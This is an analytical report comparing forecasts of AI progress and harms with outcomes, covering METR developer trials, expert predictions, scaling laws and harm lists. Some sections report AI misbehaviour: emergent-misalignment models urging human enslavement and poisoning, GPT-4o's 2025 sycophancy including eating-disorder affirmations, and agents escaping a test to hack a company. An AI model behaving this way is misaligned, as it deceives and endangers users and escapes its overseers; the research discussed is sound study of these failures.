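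The blog Second Thoughts objected that the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, had lagged most. The whole plot depends on that speedup, and the forecasters' own grading put progress on it at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this was mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, using invented numbers, they had thought that AI was making research 1.2 times as fast in early 2025 and would soon make it 1.5 times as fast. If it reached only 1.25, it covered a sixth of the expected rise. But if the true starting point was 1.0, it actually rose by 0.25, which is most of the 0.3 they had expected. In that case, they would have predicted the trend fairly well but misjudged where it started. Even so, people predicting the effects of AI research ought to know roughly how fast it is going now, and one of the forecasters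 had recently worked inside a leading lab.

Naam criticises the scenario more harshly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing it with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the AI can manage tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks the AI can manage by a factor of more than 100.

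That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the scenario forecast results on METR's tests and warned that real work would be harder. A large ratio can also mean a short delay, since AI would make up a hundredfold gap in a little over two years if task lengths doubled every four months. Naam's stronger point is that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. That finding also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, twice the share in March.

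Kokotajlo and Lifland have become more confident since then. In February Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding fully in 2029, and Lifland in the early 2030s. In November 2026 the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from their organisation, the AI Futures Project, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down.

### Good on capability, weaker elsewhere

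Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters such as Kokotajlo earned their reputation on questions that are becoming less important. They predicted AI capabilities well by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the result sounded like science fiction, and the trends continued. No comparable graph exists for how the American public will react to an AI disaster, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo thinks the forecasters' advantage will shrink because politics, culture and the economy will increasingly decide how AI turns out.

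*AI 2027* offers some support for this view. In its scenario, China brings its AI companies and their computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made rivalry with China central to a widely read series of essays in 2024. A reader of *How did Leopold do?*, a review of his predictions, pointed out that China's government had treated chips as an ordinary industry and had even held back its AI companies by discouraging imports from Nvidia. The reviewers agreed that they had given this part of his argument too little attention.

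Nardo's division is less clean than it looks. Two successes on the technical list, that companies would earn back their training costs by 2023 and that AI assistants would become common in 2026, depended on what customers wanted. Kokotajlo also correctly predicted a political event, US restrictions on China's access to chips, though he got the date wrong. His failed political forecasts were unusually detailed, and a prediction like "religious groups will build their own internet" can fail in more ways than "models will get bigger", whoever makes it. His record suggests that he forecast business fairly well and culture badly, which is a narrower finding than Nardo's.

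The political commentator Richard Hanania agrees that people in the industry were right that AI would improve very fast, but says this is different from being right that it would transform the world. He asks where the growth and job losses are if AI has improved so much.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Part of that growth came from the boom in building data centres, which adds to output whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. AI's effect on workers' productivity should show up in output per hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for productivity growth over the past two years and about the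 same as the average since 1947.

Hanania's question is a good challenge to Hinton and Altman, who expected particular changes at work by dates that have passed. It is less of a problem for Kokotajlo, who wrote in 2021 that AI would have no effect on economic growth by 2026. If anything, he underestimated how many people would use AI. He expected hundreds of millions to be talking to chatbots by then, and by his count billions are.

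The usual reply to Hanania is that economic effects take time. *AI anxiety*, an article in the pro-technology newsletter *Faster, Please!*, notes that factories needed decades to reorganise around electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American manufacturing productivity did not jump until the 1920s. Companies adopting AI have to reorganise their data, retrain staff and satisfy regulators, which can lower measured productivity before raising it. At the time of the article, fewer than one in five American business establishments used AI.

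The slowest step in a process can also limit the speed of the whole. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, the economist Garicano gives the example of cancer drugs, which need years of trials however quickly AI finds promising compounds. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, three for discovery and nine for trials and approval. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 9.3 years. Garicano, too, expects AI to be as big as the industrial revolution. But early in 2026 he could find no large fall in work for translators, customer service staff or programmers, the three groups he thought AI should affect most.

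Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who were won over when OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed people may have misunderstood the argument. Their case for slow social change never depended on models failing to improve, so rapid progress since GPT-5 does not refute it. Weak productivity growth also does not show that the builders were wrong about capability.

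Defenders of the reply about delays can use it to explain away any missing effect indefinitely. Low productivity growth in 2026 is to be expected whether or not large gains are on the way. Comparing companies would be a better test than waiting for the national figures. If delay is the explanation, businesses that reorganised early around AI should already be pulling ahead of similar businesses that bought it without reorganising.

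## Controlled tests of what engineers and researchers predict about their own work

In a randomised trial, researchers record the forecasts, decide by chance who gets to use the technology, and have a result within months. If a predicted gain doesn't appear, it is therefore hard to blame delay. Since 2025, a few trials and surveys have recorded what engineers and scientists predicted in their own line of work before they learned the results.

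### Developers who felt faster

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve, for a trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the results and methods. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take them with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

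METR also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The table shows what each forecast means for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
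| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The machine-learning experts included staff at leading AI labs. If building AI helped people foresee its effect on programmers, these experts should have predicted the result more accurately than the economists, but the two groups gave almost the same answer. The developers, who knew their own projects, were less wrong than either group, but they still expected a gain when the result was a loss.

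The developers were much better at forecasting how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. Developers find out every day how long their tasks took. But they don't do the same task both with and without AI, so a developer who spends 71 minutes on a task with AI never learns that it would have taken 60 without it. This probably explains why they learned so little from the trial. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time. Screen recordings showed that they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information when they had AI, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

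The study had only sixteen developers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The projects were also unusual, averaging more than a million lines of code that the developers knew much better than the AI did. The slowdown was larger on the tasks that developers knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or later tools. The study therefore doesn't establish that AI slows programmers down in general, but these limits are a weak excuse for the inaccurate forecasts. The developers were predicting AI's effect on their own tasks with the tools then available, and METR had given the outside experts a detailed description of the projects.

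METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing to work without AI.

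One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and two 20-hour tasks that it cuts to two hours each. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

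Some of this had happened in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The true saving in the second experiment was therefore probably larger than the measured one. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a saving of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. If that is near the truth, the developers' forecast of 24%, which was wrong for the tools they had, would have been about right for the tools of late 2025. By May 2026 METR (2026) was also surveying people about how much AI sped them up, a method it calls flawed but useful. The first trial is good evidence that the method is flawed, because developers in it misjudged how AI affected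 their speed.

### Virologists and superforecasters

Another trial allows a comparison with superforecasters. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The result mattered because AI already did very well on written questions. A researcher who helped run the trial wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

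Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete all three main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the medians:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
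| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the laboratory work best but made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they expected nearly a third of beginners to succeed even without AI. After years of practice, they may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Their median forecasts with and without AI were ten points apart and the superforecasters' were eight points apart, so both groups expected a similar gain from AI, but the trial found none.

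In a trial this small, 6.6% and 5.2% are about five and four successes, so AI may have helped a little without the trial detecting it. Even so, the superforecasters' 16% would have meant about 12 successes. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups of forecasters could also be due to chance.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that both groups of novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which may help explain the result. Keeping cells alive depends on knowing what healthy ones look like, and a video can show this better than text. The experts and superforecasters who expected AI to help had to guess how useful written answers would be to a novice doing lab work, and o3's test scores did not measure that.

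### Guessing which experiment will work

AI researchers can try only a few of their ideas, so they regularly have to predict which experiments will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how accurate such predictions are. They took pairs of methods with the same goal from published papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. For 45 pairs on language models, they recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. About two thirds had published on their topic, and the group spent nine minutes on a typical pair.

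The majority of the five was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what you would expect from tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues also give a higher figure of 60%, which counts only the most accurate researcher on each topic. But they picked these researchers after seeing the scores. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% isn't evidence of skill either.

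These 45 pairs were hard, and the researchers might have done better on easier ones. Wen and colleagues had trained an AI system on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, which is more practice of this kind than any human researcher gets. The system got 77% right across all their test questions but only 64.4% on these 45. It got 29 pairs right and the researchers got 22, a gap too small to show which is better. The benefit of the training is clearer, because the same model scored about 51% without it. Other leading models, including o3, were also close to chance, even when they could look up related papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that smaller models trained on past results predicted at least as well as the leading models.

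The 25 researchers were judging other people's ideas, and someone who designs an experiment might understand it better. There is little evidence on this, and it is discouraging. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers predicted the results of six experiments poorly, even though the person running each experiment was among them.

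Scientists in older fields also find it difficult to predict what experiments will show. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested experts and AI models on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered about 20% correctly, and AI models between 14% and 26%. (Many questions asked for a number or an explanation, so blind guessing would also have scored well below half.) But the experts were much better than the models at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models got about 20% right however predictable they rated the result. A laboratory could therefore rely on the experts' predictions for the results they rate as highly predictable, and run the experiment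 for the rest.

Nobody could have predicted all these results perfectly, because the same experiment can come out differently when repeated. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated how much this matters in machine learning. They asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and measured the errors relative to how much the score had typically moved from one experiment to the next. Assuming that each new score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.61. They repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training, and found that chance alone would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The current models' errors are about halfway between these two figures. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't score any human predictions, but they watched human experts design experiments. The most successful experts began by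 measuring how much the result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

### A model trained to write bad code

The most discussed failure to predict how an AI system would behave began as an accident. Jan Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted to know whether a model could describe behaviors it had learned in training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the trained model, when asked, rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was reasonable, but also rated its own alignment, or how well its aims matched human values, at only 40.

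They then tried questions that had nothing to do with code. The model wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and advised a woman who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. When they changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same bad code but did not give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

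When the results came out, a number of people wrote online that they were to be expected. The researchers had prepared for this. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list that mixed the real results with plausible invented ones, and asked how surprising each would be. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, as saying that those surveyed found the real results highly surprising, above all the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) interprets the preregistered survey as showing that experts failed to predict the result.

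Hiding the real results among invented ones guarded well against hindsight, but it also made the task easier than real foresight because nobody had to think of the possibility unaided. Respondents rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so their answers can't be given a Brier score. The survey also went to researchers, so it can't show whether ordinary programmers or superforecasters would have guessed better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose forecast on the mathematics olympiad had been closer than Christiano's, said he would not have predicted this result.

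Other researchers have since reproduced the effect many times. Soligo, Turner and their colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and got malicious answers up to 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% for the same three subjects. The training examples don't have to be harmful. *Position* (2026) reports rates of about 5% after training models to express odd or disgusting tastes.

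Researchers still disagree about how strong the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that the measured rate depends considerably on which AI model grades the answers and on the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes how easily researchers can make mistakes even when they study the effect deliberately. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. The experimenters then noticed that the good and bad examples differed in length, and when they evened out the lengths, the quick cure largely disappeared.

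By August 2026 researchers could predict some of this behaviour. A language model turns every prompt into a long list of numbers, which lets researchers measure how far apart two prompts are. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between ordinary questions and the harmful training examples before any harmful training. After the training, questions closer to those examples tended to get more malicious answers. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could predict a model's later scores from its internal numbers before the training.

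The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, which reduces random variation, and they report the result from the model layer where the link was strongest. Their method also predicts only which questions will go wrong, so somebody must already know that some will. Still, it led them to a result that people would probably not have guessed, which is that rewriting the same harmful examples as computer code, without changing their content, cut the misbehaviour by about half.

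### What makers predict well

Builders of AI can predict some things about a model with great accuracy before they train it. The best example is the *training loss*, which measures how badly a model guesses the next token of a text. If the model gave the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the training loss is the average over a vast number of tokens. As developers add computing power, the loss falls along a curve known as a scaling law:

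$$L(C) = L_{\min} + a\,C^{-b}$$

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *L*<sub>min</sub> is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, and *a* and *b* are constants that developers find from small test runs. The second term is a power law, so multiplying *C* by ten always shrinks it by the same factor.

Suppose that three test runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and end with losses of 2.70, 2.50 and 2.34 (the numbers are invented). The loss first dropped by 0.20 and then by 0.16, which is 0.8 times as much. If each further tenfold increase brings a drop 0.8 times as large as the one before, all the future drops together add up to 1.00 from the starting point, so the floor is 1.70. With *a* = 1 and *b* ≈ 0.097, the forecast for a run of a million units is

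$$L(10^6) = 1.70 + 0.8^6 \approx 1.96$$

According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

This is real foresight, but it requires little understanding of what goes on inside a model. An economist who was given the three test results could make the same calculation. The builders contributed by finding a quantity that changes smoothly and running tests that outsiders could not afford. The loss is also an average over so many tokens that the quirks of single answers cancel out.

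For the same reason, it is of little use for predicting how a model will act. In the example, the improvement from 2.34 to 1.96 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rises from about 10% to about 14%. Nobody could tell from that whether the model will write working programs or give dangerous advice. OpenAI also managed to predict how GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, but it wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, the smaller models had done worse as their size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

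Emergent misalignment is even harder to predict, because the training examples don't determine what the model will learn. An engineer who read all 6,000 coding examples beforehand would have found nothing in them about Hitler. A model trained on bad medical advice could become one that gives bad advice only about medicine or one that is malicious about everything, and either model would reproduce the examples. Soligo and colleagues produced the narrow model by adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without the penalty, training produced the general one, which fitted the examples better and was harder to disturb. They learned this by comparing the two models after training.

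Builders could try to predict a model's behaviour as they predict its loss, by training a small model first and extrapolating. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, this would have been falsely reassuring. GPT-4o mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, showed no misalignment after the same training unless the researchers asked it to answer in code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that researchers have since produced the effect in models of many sizes, so developers can now test for it in small ones. Any developer could have run such a test in 2024, but nobody then had a reason to ask a coding model for marital advice.

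## What AI developers looked for, and what their deployed systems did

Developers may miss a harm because they could not foresee it or because, like Oppenheimer's scientists, they never tried to. Before comparing AI developers' predictions with what happened, it therefore helps to know how often they tried to make any.

### Do researchers look?

Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities about their work's unintended effects on society (*That's important, but*, 2023). Nine worked mainly on AI, and the others on subjects such as robotics, security and virtual reality. All 20 said that researchers should consider such effects, but none did so as a regular part of their own research. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none.

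Eighteen of the 20 had already seen their own work have unintended effects, so inexperience was not the whole reason. Most found out about the effects after they happened. One researcher put a demo of a language system online, expecting few people to try it. The public submitted more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter. Another changed research topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project.

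The researchers gave several reasons for not looking ahead. Universities reward them for publishing quickly, and thinking about social effects slows them down. Many did not know where to begin. Junior researchers expected their supervisors to spot problems, while some professors assumed students had learned to do it in ethics courses. Several relied on their university's ethics board, but those boards protect people who take part in experiments, and US rules stop the boards from considering a project's wider effects on society. Others thought their work was too well-meant or too obscure to do harm.

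The interviewees may have overstated the importance of time, because people are more comfortable saying they are too busy to foresee harm than saying they can't. A better test is to look at what researchers write when they are required to predict harm.

Before 2020, AI papers hardly ever mentioned harm. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), read 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and found that only 1% discussed any negative potential. For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of the papers opted out, for instance by writing "not applicable", and 80% of the statements contained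 the word "negative" or a synonym. Counting words is a crude method, and the two sets of papers differ, but the increase is so large that the earlier papers must have left out harms mostly because nobody asked about them.

The statements were less impressive as forecasts. They averaged 169 words, and words for "positive" appeared more often than words for "negative". Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of them closely in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some described only benefits. Others named a whole field in which people might use the work but didn't explain what would change there, or said that everything depended on the application. Bias came up in 24% of the sample, privacy in 19% and effects on labour in 6%. A warning that a method might reproduce bias would fit hundreds of papers, so it shows that the researcher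 has followed the public debate about AI but reveals little about whether they understand the consequences of their own method.

Authors had little reason to write better statements. Reviewers could not reject a paper for a poor statement alone. In a survey of 50 researchers that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on theirs. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Several of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing GPT-3's possible harms. In 2021 the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist asking authors whether they have discussed potential negative effects.

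Many AI researchers also know little about the arguments of people who study AI's dangers full time. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only the name. This is the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to seek things that help with most goals, such as staying switched on. However, 41% knew equally little about Markov random fields, a standard textbook tool in their own subject, so the gap partly reflects ordinary specialisation.

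People who knew the safety terms worried more. Only 15% of those familiar with *scalable oversight*, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that sceptics may not have come across the arguments, but it could also be that people who find the danger silly see no reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent a randomly chosen short text, which was either one of three warnings about dangerous technology or an ordinary news article. None of the texts clearly changed people's views, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

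Some respondents must also have had the idea without knowing safety researchers' term for it, since about half (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

### Two lists of harms

AI companies have sometimes looked much harder for possible consequences than university researchers did. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists four good uses and four malicious ones that the company expected. Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever were among its authors, so some of the people who built the model were also forecasting its effects. OpenAI then released larger and larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of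 Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports what OpenAI had learned by November.

Two years later, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, produced a much longer list. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks, from leaks of private data to damage to creative work. The group came from several disciplines and drew on linguistics, studies of race and gender, news reports and the work of campaigning organisations, as well as technical papers.

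The table compares some of the items on these lists with later events.

| Consequence | In the lists? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people write text and code | Yes, OpenAI | Happened, on a very large scale |
| More capable chatbots | Yes, OpenAI | Happened |
| False information does harm in law or medicine | Yes, DeepMind | Happened: in 2023 a New York judge fined lawyers who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT |
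| People rely too much on chatbots that seem human | Yes, DeepMind | Happened, though its extent is in dispute |
| Fake articles and social media posts for propaganda | Yes, both | Happened, with less effect than OpenAI feared |
| People ask a chatbot for deeply personal advice | Not among OpenAI's expected uses | Common by 2025, to OpenAI's surprise |
| Users' approval trains a chatbot to flatter them | Not a heading in either list | Happened in April 2025 |
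| AI agents break out of a test and hack a company | Outside DeepMind's scope | Happened in July 2026 |

Most of the large consequences are on one list or the other, which is better than one would expect from the university interviews. But neither list gives probabilities or dates, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for either. A longer list is also more likely to include whatever happens later, and there is no penalty for listing harms that never occur. DeepMind's list was also only partly a forecast, because Weidinger and colleagues marked some risks as already "observed" and the rest as "anticipated".

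The four malicious uses OpenAI listed all involved someone using the model to deceive or abuse other people. DeepMind's list also covered harm to users themselves, for example from trusting a human-like chatbot too much or telling it private information. The DeepMind group had two more years of evidence and a wider range of expertise. Since much of its material came from people who did not build language models, its success is better evidence that reading widely improves foresight than that skill at building models does.

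OpenAI noticed one use that later became very common, writing schoolwork, but treated it as minor. Solaiman and colleagues suggested that online platforms might have to track details such as how long a text took to write in order to detect language models, and gave the education system as an example. Students began using ChatGPT for homework three years later. The same researchers' table of GPT-2's uses listed chatbots under entertainment, next to games. The table recorded what people were already doing with the model rather than predicting future uses, but it suggests that conversation played a small part in how the company pictured the technology.

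DeepMind deliberately left out runaway agents. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and referred readers to other work on AI safety. They also excluded systems that combine language with images or robotics. Both limits made the task manageable, but a reader who took the 21 risks for a complete list would have been unprepared for some of what followed.

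### Propaganda on a smaller scale

OpenAI's fear about propaganda is the easiest of its forecasts to follow, because the company has published reports on the campaigns it catches.

GPT-2 could already produce the convincing text OpenAI feared. Solaiman and colleagues report that researchers at Cornell University had it continue a *New York Times* story and picked out the most readable results, which readers rated about as credible as the real article. Yet when OpenAI monitored public forums, it found people discussing misuse but hardly anyone with the skill to carry it out. By November 2019 it had concluded that unskilled troublemakers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. It was less sure about groups with government backing, which are harder to observe. It also expected that easy-to-use tools would eventually help unskilled people misuse language models, but said it could not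 predict when.

OpenAI rates influence campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. The ratings below come from four OpenAI reports.

| Report | Campaign | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 or lower |
| February 2025 | Chinese operation that placed articles in Latin American media | 4 |
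| August 2026 | Fake think tank linked to Russia | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Russian operation in Latin America | 5 |

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI disrupts threat actors that were using its AI models* reports that in 2024 OpenAI called the change "evolution, not revolution", because the operators were still struggling to reach real people. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use* gives OpenAI's low ratings for that year. OpenAI rated the Chinese articles higher because they may have reached a much wider audience, though the operators had probably paid to publish at least some of them. The fake think tank looked convincing and had supposed expert affiliates, but the Council on Foreign Relations found that most of its posts received few views.

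The October 2026 operation was the first that OpenAI had rated as high as 5, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Mass-produced text contributed little to its success. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement had killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news outlet covered one of them, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to make fake material.

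An Iranian operation exposed at the same time relied more on AI-written text. It used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One hard-working writer could produce that many, since it amounts to six or seven articles a month. OpenAI had worried in 2019 about a flood of easily produced text. These campaigns instead lacked an audience, which they got by using the reputation of a newspaper, a school or a research institute. WXXI News reports that articles in established outlets appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

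These reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught using its own products, so they would miss a group that runs a freely available model on its own computers. The operators' accounts of their success are also unreliable, since they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. Warnings like OpenAI's may have encouraged platforms to improve their defences, which would make the original fear look more exaggerated than it was. The 2024 conclusion that such campaigns rarely reach anyone already looks too reassuring. Still, OpenAI was right in 2019 about what its model could do, but too worried about how soon people would use it that way.

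### The update that flattered users

OpenAI missed a problem that affected ordinary users when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users excessively, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is usually called *sycophancy*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied.

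OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model flatter users more. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Along with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

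A small example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9 (the numbers are invented). If the main signal has weight *w* and the clicks have the rest, the total scores are

$$\text{honest} = 8w + 5(1-w), \qquad \text{flattering} = 6w + 9(1-w)$$

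At *w* = 0.8, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering answer scores 6.6. If one change lowers *w* to 0.7, the honest answer still leads, 7.1 to 6.9. If a second change then lowers *w* to 0.6, the flattering answer leads, 7.2 to 6.8. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen no problem. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more flattering.

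Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, though they also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide. A small group of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The company had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its published rules for the model discouraged it, but no test before release measured flattery. Staff were also researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

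The trial with users was also weak because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had helped train the model. If users approved of flattery during training, they would approve of it in the trial too, so a good result was poor evidence that the model was behaving properly.

OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model and judge how it behaves, came closest to catching the problem. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in tone, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on favourable numbers rather than this vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

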